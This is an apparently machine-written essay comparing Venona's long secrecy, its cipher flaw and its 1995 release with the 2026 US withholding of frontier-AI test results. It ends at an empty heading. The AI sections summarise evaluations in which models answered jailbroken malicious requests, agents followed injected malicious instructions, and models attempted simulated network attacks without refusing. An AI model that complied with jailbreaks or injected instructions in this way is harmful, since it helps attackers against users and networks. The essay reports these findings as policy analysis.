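# Venona's Fifteen Years of Secrecy and the Withholding of Dangerous AI Capability Findings

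## What Venona was and what an AI capability evaluation is

Venona was a United States programme that decrypted Soviet intelligence telegrams, most of them from 1942 to 1946. The US Army began the work on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, its code-breaking centre in Virginia. The National Security Agency (NSA), which later took over the Army's code-breaking, closed the programme on 1 October 1980 but kept the results classified until 11 July 1995. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved more than three years earlier, and the newest telegram was 47 years old.

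Governments now test frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. In 2026, US agencies largely stopped publishing the results. Whether lessons from Venona apply to this secrecy depends on the details of both cases.

### The cipher and its flaw

A Soviet code clerk in New York disguised each message twice. The steps described here follow Smithsonian magazine's *How to Cipher Like a Soviet* (2018), but the digits are invented. The clerk first opened a codebook, which listed a four-digit number for each common word or phrase. Suppose the message is "meeting with courier on Tuesday" and the codebook gives 3817, 0452, 9106, 2274 and 6639 for the five words. The clerk joins these digits and splits them into groups of five.

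The clerk then encrypts the code digits with a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits with 60 five-digit groups to the page. Moscow holds the only other copy. The clerk writes the next unused groups, called the key, under the code digits and adds each pair of digits without carrying, so 8 + 6 makes 4.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code digits | 38170 | 45291 | 06227 | 46639 |
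| Key from the pad | 56418 | 90735 | 27764 | 81350 |
| Digits sent | 84588 | 35926 | 23981 | 27989 |

The clerk in Moscow subtracts the same key and looks up the resulting numbers in the codebook. An eavesdropper without the pad cannot read the message, even with a stolen codebook. The group 84588 came from 38170 if the key was 56418, or from 11111 if the key was 73477, and because the key digits are random, the two keys are equally likely.

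All of this holds only if nobody uses a page twice. Benson and Warner (1996) report in *Venona* that in early 1942 the cipher centre of the KGB (the Soviet state security service, which earlier had other names) printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads. They say the reason is unknown, but Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, thinks it was probably the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. The duplicates went to different users, so no clerk had reason to notice the repetition.

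Now suppose that a Soviet trade official in Washington has a duplicate of the page in the table and enciphers a telegram about shipments whose first code digits are 70263. Adding the key 56418 gives 26671. An analyst who has intercepted both telegrams can subtract one group from the other, digit by digit and without borrowing: 84588 − 26671 = 68917. The same number results from subtracting the two sets of code digits, 38170 − 70263. Writing *P* for code digits, *K* for the key and *C* for the digits sent, the general rule is

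*C*₁ − *C*₂ = (*P*₁ + *K*) − (*P*₂ + *K*) = *P*₁ − *P*₂, for each digit modulo 10.

The random key cancels out, leaving the difference between two ordinary official texts. If the analyst guesses from other trade telegrams that this one begins with 70263, she can recover the key, 56418, and then the first code digits of the spy message, 38170. A wrong guess will usually produce digits that make no sense as code.

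Cryptanalysts call two messages enciphered with the same key a "depth of two". Trade telegrams, mostly about American war supplies, were the most numerous. Their text was of no interest, according to the secret history that Benson (1995) wrote for NSA with the cryptanalyst Cecil Phillips, but they mattered because a key page used for a trade telegram could match one used for a KGB message.

Finding the matches was a separate task. In the autumn of 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found signs of duplicate pages in the trade telegrams. A year later, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that KGB clerks included an unenciphered group of key in each message to show where on the pad they had started. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA* explains that if the same group appeared in the same position in two messages, the two were in depth, meaning they had been enciphered with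 the same key.

Once the analysts had removed the key, they had code numbers but no codebook. The linguist Meredith Gardner rebuilt the codebook by studying how the numbers recurred, and on 20 December 1946 he read a list of leading scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Progress came a word or two at a time. Crowell (1995), in *Remembrances of VENONA*, recalls that whenever the analysts recovered a word, they went back through every other message in which its number appeared. William Crowell had managed the division that housed the project and was NSA's deputy director when the agency released the results.

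### What the programme produced

Analysts were never able to read most of the telegrams. Benson reports that they could read 1.8 percent of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow for 1942, 15 percent for 1943 and 49 percent for 1944. For the KGB's Washington office, they could read 1.5 percent of the 1945 messages. Finding a duplicate page did not guarantee a translation. By August 1958 analysts had matched 3,116 KGB messages but issued only 1,266 translations. NSA's Venona archive eventually held about 700,000 messages in 1,391 boxes, and the translations filled four.

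In Venona, a translation is the English text of one decrypted message, with the analysts' notes on who or what each covername stood for. It has gaps where the analysts could not break the code or the cipher. The raw traffic is the intercepted messages, still enciphered. NSA handled the release of the two very differently.

Counts of the translations differ. NSA's *Response to DCI on VENONA*, a May 1995 briefing for the Director of Central Intelligence, gives about 2,200. Crowell's foreword to Benson and Warner, dated August 1996, gives some 2,900 released messages, and NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) gives a total of about 3,000. Benson wrote both the 1995 summary and the later history but does not explain the increase. The low figure was still in use in October 1995, when a monograph accompanying Crowell's *Note to DCI* (1995) put the number of translations still to be released at roughly 1,800.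 The next three releases contained at least 2,350. The last of them included some trade and Foreign Ministry messages, which a count of spy traffic would have excluded. Analysts had rarely translated such messages, however, so they can explain only a little of the difference. The most likely explanation is that the first tally was incomplete. NSA later found another 24 KGB translations that it had overlooked.

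The translations showed Soviet officers running agents inside the Manhattan Project, the State and Treasury Departments and the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. They helped lead investigators to the physicist Klaus Fuchs, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. According to the Cryptologic Almanac, the decrypts identified more than 200 people with links to Soviet intelligence. Much of the material is more routine, covering arrangements for meetings, quarrels between officers and the hunt for sailors who had jumped ship in American ports. The KGB also gave covernames to people it merely discussed, including President Roosevelt (KAPITAN), so having a covername did not mean that someone was a spy.

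Several agencies shared the work. The FBI learned of it in 1947 and identified suspects from the covernames. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, joined in 1948, and the CIA followed a few years later. Meanwhile, Soviet agents had given Moscow some warning of the project.

### How the United States classifies information

President Obama set out the classification rules in Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, and NSA cited that order when it released, in 2014, its 1995 briefing papers on Venona. Under the order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate the power can make the original decision to classify information. Anyone who later quotes or summarises the material carries the marking over.

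Classification also has three requirements concerning the information itself. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight listed subjects, which include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The classification level depends on that damage, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

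An agency can put a subject into a compartment, which only named people can access, whatever their clearance. "Venona" was a codeword for one such compartment. Benson and Warner explain that officials stamped it on a small number of documents to limit access to one code-breaking success.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a breach of the law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. This ban is limited because many embarrassing facts are also sensitive, and an official who classifies one for its sensitivity has broken no rule. Time limits give firmer protection. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless the agency can claim an exemption, such as the one for information whose release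 would impair American cryptologic systems or activities.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the material that fuels them, "Restricted Data" from the moment they exist, without an official having to classify them. The definition does not require that the government own or produce the data. Congress has passed no such law for biology, chemistry or computer security.

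The condition of government ownership matters a great deal for AI. When government staff test a model and write up the findings, the government has produced the information and may be able to classify it. The order generally does not cover results from tests that a company runs on its own model for its own purposes, however alarming they are. An agency can also keep a result from the public without classifying it, by not publishing it and waiting for someone to ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records subject to listed exemptions.

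### What a capability evaluation consists of

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Developers, outside firms and government bodies run these tests. One such body is CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which became CAISSI in 2026. A dangerous capability finding shows that a model could materially help cause serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a pathogen or by breaking into protected computer networks.

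In the second case, again with invented numbers, the testers build 40 simulated networks as test items and hide a string of characters in each. The model gets a command line and has to find the string, which a computer can check without human judgement. Biology tests more often use questions with expert-written answers, or trials in which some volunteers work with the model and others without it.

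How well the model does depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most it can do. Given only a bare instruction, a model may fail to break into a network that it can enter once it has a scratchpad, a set of hacking tools and a few worked examples. Testers may also use a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse harmful requests. Since a better method might always bring out more, a score shows only the minimum the model can do, and a poor score is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

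The score also has to be interpreted carefully. If the model gets into a given network on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Both figures describe the same model accurately, but the second may matter more if an attacker can retry without penalty. The sample is also small, so a model that gets into 24 of the 40 networks scores 60 percent with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

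A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer or the government has decided to act. Thresholds usually describe real-world consequences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, sets one of its biological thresholds at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Testers have to infer from a test score whether a model has reached such a threshold. They often compare the score with human experts' scores on the same questions, but reasonable people can disagree about what that comparison implies about real-world harm.

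The argument ends in a written finding. A full finding gives the model version, the test items, the elicitation method, the score and its uncertainty, and the testers' judgement about the threshold. The judgement may fit into a sentence of little use to an attacker, but the items and the elicitation method can amount to a set of instructions.

NSA divided its Venona material in a similar way in 1995. It was ready to release nearly all the translations once GCHQ agreed, but planned to withhold some names for privacy. It also planned to withhold all the raw traffic to protect its sources and methods, meaning the people, access and techniques a government uses to obtain secret information. Which of these reasons for secrecy apply to a finding about an AI model, and how much stronger is the case for secrecy when the finding itself could help someone do harm?

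## How Venona stayed secret after 1980 and how it was released

NSA closed Venona because its managers doubted that the old telegrams would expose many more spies. The earliest decision NSA has published on whether the translations still needed to be secret dates from September 1994, almost fourteen years later. The agency made that decision because two outsiders had requested the records under FOIA.

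### Why the work stopped

NSA analysts spent 37 years on a fixed stock of messages. Robert Louis Benson, the NSA security officer who became the programme's historian, writes in NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #6* that the FBI, the CIA and the allied services wanted the work to continue because they were still following leads and hoped to identify the remaining covernames.

In 1977 William Crowell, then acting chief of the division that housed the small Venona group, decided that the programme should end in about two years. The group asked the agencies that used the translations what they still needed, and estimated its chances of finding more duplicated key. In 1978 NSA chose 1 October 1980 as the end date. In September 1978 David Blee, head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, invited NSA, the FBI and the allied services to form a committee to judge what the last two years might yield.

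They yielded 39 new translations and eight revised ones. Benson calls some of the new ones quite significant, though mainly for counterintelligence research. In January 1980 Bill Kulp, one of the heads of the Venona unit, wrote a final evaluation and advised NSA to end the project on schedule. His reasons were that the material was old, that investigators had trouble pursuing such cases or finding other records to check them against, and that the analysts had got all they could from the most important messages. Three analysts, Mildred Hayes, Angela Nanni and Janice Cram, worked until the end.

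In 1995, Crowell said that NSA had closed Venona because it could no longer reasonably expect the people named in the telegrams to be alive or still spying. Hatch, NSA's former historian, says senior officials thought that more information might emerge, but not enough to justify the expense. Both explanations concern the value of further work, but they also weakened one argument for secrecy, because publishing a covername cannot spoil an investigation that nobody is running. Other arguments remained, such as protecting code-breaking methods and respecting Britain's share in the project. Venona stayed classified after the work stopped, and Benson's account of the shutdown mentions no discussion of these arguments or of release.

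### The history that Benson could not write

Benson (1995) recalls that in about 1981 he offered to write a history of Venona in the evenings and on occasional weekends. The chief of the NSA unit that had run the programme refused, saying the matter was too sensitive, and Benson could not convince him that a member of the Office of Security was the right person for the job. Benson repeated the offer a few times over the years, without success.

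The history he eventually wrote was itself Top Secret, so "too sensitive" in 1981 meant too sensitive even for a classified book. The age of the telegrams cannot explain this. Hatch notes that in the same decade NSA was releasing ULTRA decrypts, from Allied code-breaking in the Second World War, and some of those messages were as old as the Soviet ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that the governments behind most of the ULTRA messages had fallen in 1945, while the Soviet Union was still NSA's main target.

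Benson tried again in May 1991, and this time his managers were enthusiastic. Crowell, by then NSA's chief of staff, wanted a detailed history "on the shelf" until the time and the audience were right. The approval came seven months before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse cannot have prompted it, although the thaw of the preceding years may have helped. It is clearer that the decision-maker had changed. Crowell had worked on Venona in the 1970s and had believed even then that someone should write its history.

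Benson and Cecil Phillips, one of the original code-breakers, worked on the project from June 1991 to June 1993. When Crowell wrote the foreword in March 1995, he was still releasing the book only to a limited readership in the American and British intelligence agencies. NSA released parts of the book to the public in 2004 and 2006, years after it released the translations.

### What the public could already read

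By the time Benson got his approval, the secret had been leaking for a decade. The journalist David Martin wrote about the broken Soviet cables in *Wilderness of Mirrors*, published in 1980, the year Venona closed. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who had worked from the decrypts with Meredith Gardner, revealed more in *The FBI-KGB War* in 1986. According to a review of the book (Kirkus Reviews, 1986), Lamphere wrote that deciphered cables led the FBI to Judith Coplon of the Justice Department, Klaus Fuchs and his courier Harry Gold, and David Greenglass and the Rosenbergs. He added that the Soviets had quickly learned of the breakthrough through Kim Philby and his fellow British spies. In 1987 Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, the British security service, discussed Venona by name in *Spycatcher*.

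A reader of these books in 1987 could therefore learn that American analysts had read Soviet spy cables, which famous cases had come out of them, and that Moscow had known about the codebreaking for decades. But no reader could get the text of the messages, so historians could not check whether Lamphere had described them correctly.

Officials responded to the leaks inconsistently. Hatch reports that Lamphere asked to read the Venona documents for his memoirs and was refused because they were still highly classified. (Hatch places this in the early 1990s, but the memoirs had come out in 1986, so either the refusal came earlier or Lamphere was planning another book.) The CIA was more relaxed, and in October 1993 it issued *Of Moles and Molehunters*, a survey of books on counterintelligence that reviews Martin, Lamphere and Wright among others. At about the same time, Benson wrote in a Top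 Secret document inside NSA that the name Venona had "now widely appeared in open sources".

Under the classification rules, then as now, an unauthorised disclosure does not declassify anything. There is some sense in this, because a government that confirmed every accurate leak would tell its adversaries which leaks were accurate. The argument was weak for Venona, however, because Moscow knew more about the programme than readers of *Spycatcher* did. Philby had been the British liaison officer in Washington, and William Weisband, a linguist, had worked for the Army's code-breaking organisation. Hatch thinks Moscow probably never learned how many messages the Americans had read, but confirming that the programme existed would not have revealed the number.

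### Two requests and a partial admission

In August 1993 Sanho Tree of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group in Washington, asked NSA for the contents of the Venona intercepts. NSA's *FOIA Appeal* (1995) recounts that the agency withheld every document in full and that Tree appealed in November. Arnold Beichman of the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford University, made a similar request, received the same answer and also appealed.

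A staff paper filed with NSA's *FOIA Appeals for VENONA Documents* (1994) explains that NSA's FOIA office had admitted that the United States intercepted encoded Soviet messages called Venona, but had not admitted that anyone could decode them. Lamphere had described the decoding in a book seven years before the refusal.

NSA habitually treats the mere fact that it has worked against a country's communications as a secret in its own right. Officials did not formally declassify the fact that the United States had targeted the Soviet Union until 13 June 1997, when they issued NSA's *Declassification Guidance 005-97* (1997), which covered the years 1945 to 1963. Twelve days later they moved the starting date back to 1939, after noticing they had left out Venona. By then, Venona translations had been available online for more than a year and a half.

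In 1993 NSA took the Venona records out of their compartment but kept them Top Secret. The staff paper gives neither the reason nor the month, so it is unclear whether the change came before or after Tree's request. The change did not directly benefit the public, but it let more people inside NSA handle the records, and the agency needed several offices to agree before it could answer the appeals.

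At first the staff expected to uphold the refusal. Then one office, which the papers identify only as A952, pointed out that the files contained unclassified material that NSA could separate from the rest. This mattered legally because FOIA requires an agency to release any "reasonably segregable" portion of a record, meaning whatever is left after the exempt parts are removed.

Benson and Phillips joined NSA's lawyers, FOIA staff and operations staff at a meeting to consider what harm a partial release might do. Everyone agreed to withhold the raw traffic, the decrypts and some of the analysts' working papers. They thought that the translations, Benson's history and seven boxes of notes might contain releasable information. The staff paper, dated 22 July 1994, set out four options:

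- affirm the original denial;
- write a new document for the requesters;
- move the records to mandatory declassification review, a separate procedure for reconsidering classified records;
- process the records under FOIA and release the segregable parts.

The lawyers and the FOIA staff recommended the last option, although NSA could probably have defended a complete denial in court. A 1959 statute allows the agency to withhold information about its activities, and FOIA exempts information that such a statute protects.

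### Waiting for GCHQ

The decision fell to Crowell, who had become NSA's deputy director. Beichman's request was ambiguous, so the FOIA office had checked with him and learned that he wanted only the original Soviet messages and the translations. In a memo of 20 September 1994, Crowell narrowed the task accordingly and concluded that NSA could withhold the original messages and the decrypts completely. The translations might have unclassified portions, so he ordered his staff to find out whether they could release any.

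He also put the steps in an order that gave Britain control of the timing. NSA would first tell the British its plans and ask them to let it start reviewing the translations. While it waited, the staff would plan for publicity and write a guide matching each FOIA exemption to the kinds of information that needed protection. Once Britain agreed, the lawyers would tell Tree and Beichman that a review was under way. If GCHQ did not reply, the review, the release, and the letter telling the requesters that NSA had reconsidered would all be delayed.

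NSA wrote to GCHQ three days later. According to a briefing NSA prepared in May 1995, it asked GCHQ to agree that the entire Venona collection no longer needed protection. This was much more than Crowell's memo had called for, and presumably harder for a British official to approve quickly. NSA also gave GCHQ sample translations, marked in colour to show what NSA intended to protect and what it had to clear with other agencies.

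Nearly eight months later GCHQ had still not agreed, and NSA has published no explanation for the delay. GCHQ was probably not opposed in principle in May, because it approved the release of sensitive British material within months. NSA's *Analytical notes for second VENONA release* (1995) records that GCHQ had no objection to the messages on British activities that NSA referred to it for that release. In December 1995, according to NSA, GCHQ also cleared eleven messages for the third release about British government activities and Donald Maclean, whose case was one of the most embarrassing spy cases in British history. GCHQ may have had no pressing reason to answer a very broad question in May, since the FOIA requests were an American problem.

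Requesters faced long delays. FOIA gives an agency twenty working days to decide an appeal. Tree filed his appeal in November 1993, and NSA sent him an interim reply eighteen months later.

### Deutch's question

In May 1995 John Deutch became Director of Central Intelligence, the official who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. Within days he asked NSA about Venona. On 19 May, after Deutch had talked to NSA's director, Admiral Michael McConnell, Crowell sent Deutch a summary of the project and a paper on the state of the declassification. Crowell wrote in the covering note that he had followed the issue for most of his NSA career, and that NSA intended to release the story as soon as it could get "all the players to agree".

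Deutch's reply, or a later conversation, changed the plan. According to NSA's summary of the Tree case, the deputy director decided at Deutch's request to process the American portions of the material for release, although GCHQ had still not approved. NSA could do this without overruling Britain because many of the translations concerned Soviet spying in the United States and raised no British issue. It could have divided the collection the same way in September 1994, but it sought agreement on everything at once, so a few sensitive messages held up the release of thousands.

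After that, NSA moved fast. It wrote to Tree on 31 May that the documents were under review. An index of the declassification papers published by NSA shows that staff were already planning a public event by 5 June. On 11 July, 53 days after Crowell's note, Deutch announced at CIA headquarters the release of 49 translations, all concerning Soviet espionage against the atomic bomb project. Tree received copies, with deletions, and a notice of his right to sue over what NSA had withheld.

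According to CIA's *Press Release on VENONA Documents* (1995), the ceremony honoured many of the people who had worked on the project, and the guests included Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, and David Kahn, the historian of code-breaking. Deutch told them that the intelligence agencies hold national security secrets in trust for the American people and do not own them. The agencies must guard a secret while it is relevant to protecting the country's freedom, he said in *DCI John M. Deutch at VENONA Press Conference* (1995), and then they are obliged to make it public. By that standard, NSA should have regularly reviewed whether the translations still needed to be secret from 1980 onwards, but nothing in its published papers suggests that it did.

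### How long the secrecy lasted

Deutch promised to release the remaining translations within a year, and NSA nearly met that deadline. The table lists the five main releases. The agencies announced the first two dates. The others are approximate, based on the letters and memos NSA wrote to accompany each release.

| Release | Date | Main contents | Translations | Time since closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
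| First | 11 July 1995 | Atomic espionage | 49 | 14 years 9 months |
| Second | 12 October 1995 | KGB in New York, 1942–43 | Over 220 | 15 years |
| Third | Early 1996 | KGB in New York and Washington, 1944–45 | Over 500 | About 15 years 5 months |
| Fourth | July 1996 | KGB in San Francisco and Mexico City; Soviet military intelligence in New York and Washington | About 850 | 15 years 9 months |
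| Fifth | Autumn 1996 | Messages to and from Europe, Latin America and Australia; trade and diplomatic messages | 1,358 | 16 years |

The statement that Venona stayed secret for more than fifteen years after it closed is therefore true of nearly everything except the first release. On 1 October 1995, exactly fifteen years after the closure, the public had 49 of the roughly 3,000 translations, less than 2 percent. The second release came eleven days later. By the table's counts, the median translation came out in the fourth release, about fifteen years and nine months after the closure.

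In August 1996, Crowell wrote in a conference volume published by the CIA that NSA had released about 2,900 messages. NSA had released only about 1,600 by then. The fifth release, by far the largest, was still weeks away, and Crowell was presumably writing for people who would read the book in October.

Most of the delay after July 1995 came from reviewing the texts. The second release had been due in September, and Crowell told Deutch that considerable energy had gone into settling privacy questions. British review mattered most at the end. According to NSA's *Analytical notes for fifth Venona release* (1996), GCHQ had reviewed 999 of the 1,358 messages in that batch, including Moscow's traffic with London, Stockholm and Canberra. GCHQ's reviewers whited out their deletions, whereas NSA blacked out its own. To avoid redoing the pages, NSA passed them on as they were, with an explanation,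 and gave the requesters thirty days to object.

A sixth release added the 24 overlooked translations and some names that NSA had earlier withheld. NSA kept the raw traffic closed and later turned down a request for it, according to MuckRock's *NSA rejections hint lingering VENONA secrets*.

Almost fourteen years passed before Crowell decided to seek a release. NSA and GCHQ then took about two years to publish the translations, including the eight months lost at the start. Reviewing thousands of fragmentary messages about named people was hard work, but it accounts for only a small part of the public's wait.

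### Who deserves the credit

Accounts differ on what led to the release. Hatch, who received the documents on NSA's behalf at the ceremony, says that the agency acted in response to the FOIA appeals. The History News Network gives most of the credit to Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and reports that he learned of Venona as chairman of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy. HistoryNet reports that the commission ordered the declassification.

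HistoryNet's version does not fit the record. Congress had set up the commission to study secrecy and recommend changes, and the commission published its report in 1997, after the five main releases. According to NSA's papers, Crowell made the decisions, one of them at Deutch's request.

The milder claim about Moynihan is harder to judge. NSA's *More Declassification?* credits him with promoting the release and dates his commission's work to 1995 and 1996. If he first heard of Venona through the commission, he cannot have prompted the decision of September 1994, but he could well have prompted Deutch's question in May. The report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy lists Deutch as a member too, so the two men had an obvious occasion to discuss Venona. A conversation between them would have left no trace in NSA's files, which are the source of most of what is known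 about the decision. Moynihan probably helped to speed up the release, but there is no good evidence that he started it.

Timing also helped those who wanted the records released. The *1994 annual report* to the President on the classification system lists three orders that Bill Clinton signed between November 1994 and April 1995. One declassified almost 50 million pages in the National Archives, another opened early satellite photographs, and the third replaced the Cold War classification rules. An official who proposed releasing Venona in May 1995 was therefore in line with government policy, unlike Benson in 1981. But all three orders came after Crowell's memo, so they help to explain the speed of the final weeks better than the original decision.

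That decision needed both the requesters and the insiders. Tree and Beichman were the first to oblige NSA to give an answer, but they could not make it a favourable one. The staff were at first inclined to refuse again. The office that identified the segregable material changed the advice, and Crowell, the deputy director, who had wanted the story told since the 1970s, accepted it. His sympathy was evidently not enough without a request that the law required him to answer. He could have pressed for release before the appeals arrived, but in 1991 he asked for a secret history to keep on a shelf, and in March 1995 he still described its readership as necessarily limited.

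Deutch ended the wait for Britain's approval. GCHQ later approved what NSA sent it, so it would probably have agreed without him, and the translations might have appeared some months later. Without the two requests, the delay could easily have run to years. Tree and Beichman, who had no access to the secret or authority over it, deserve the most credit.

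## What the US government now withholds about tests of frontier AI

Four easily confused kinds of information about tests of frontier models are now withheld from the public in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 called for a classified process to test how well models can hack. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has unclassified results that it no longer publishes. The White House has finished rules for testing models before release and will not show them to the public. AI companies also withhold some of what they know about their own models. The legal grounds differ, and the government has given almost no public reason for CAISI's decision to stop publishing.

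### What CAISI used to publish

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", to publish its evaluations. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

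The security results were more lopsided. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to drop its refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, welcomed the report as evidence that "American AI dominates". Two months later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

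These reports included American models mainly for comparison. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, also had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing would take place in classified environments. So even before the summer of 2026, the public had no promise of seeing pre-release results for American models.

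### The instruction to stop

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. When asked about the pause, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor explained the instruction.

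CAISI kept publishing for a time after the reported instruction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, a month after the instruction, but it cites a stock market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it on or after that day. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

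| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

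The four models scored similarly on science questions but very differently on hacking. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, in overall ability, and Claude Opus 4.6, four months older, in hacking. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI published these scores but kept some of its test items private, including its questions on sensitive biology.

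A second report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to make its new model, Kimi K3, available for download. CAISI produced it jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average the model reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, though they cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders.

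Both July reports place a Chinese model behind the American leaders. The most likely explanation for their release is that officials made an exception for Chinese models, since the Action Plan called for such reports. But that exception was odd if officials were worried that findings about Mythos might spread. The GLM-5.2 report includes a score for how well Mythos Preview builds attacks, which CAISI obtained from a version with the developer's system-level safeguards switched off.

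Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 30 June asking them to let CAISI publish again, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why CAISI was no longer publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). He was right about the propaganda findings, because the GLM-5.2 report has no section on them, although the DeepSeek evaluation did. Fear of helping attackers cannot explain that omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats Chinese propaganda does not help anyone build a weapon.

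The two institutes last updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August. On 8 November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News, reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. If the Journal was right that the pause was meant to last while agencies carried out the order, it should have been short, because the order's deadline for the work on testing was 1 August.

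AP, citing two anonymous former officials, also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. The centre was in a weak position to resist, as its budget is $10 million a year and it had lost one director within days of his appointment in April and another in July. Some critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Informal reporting also tends to leave fewer records to request under FOIA.

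### The classified tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 deals with model testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up two separate things.

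The order required the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with the public.

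They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model under development counts as covered. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would get early access so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

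The classified part covers only hacking, which is narrower than many accounts suggest. A finding about biological weapons falls outside it, although an official could still classify such a finding under the ordinary rules if the government had produced it. The order describes the process as classified but leaves open whether a bare result, such as the fact that a certain model passed the threshold, is also secret. It gives no specific reason for the secrecy, and its opening section refers only in general terms to "new national security considerations".

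CAISI has no leading role in this. The order mentions NIST, CAISI's parent, only as a channel for consulting the Commerce Department, and the Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has questioned whether CISA can do its share, because the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

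### The unpublished framework

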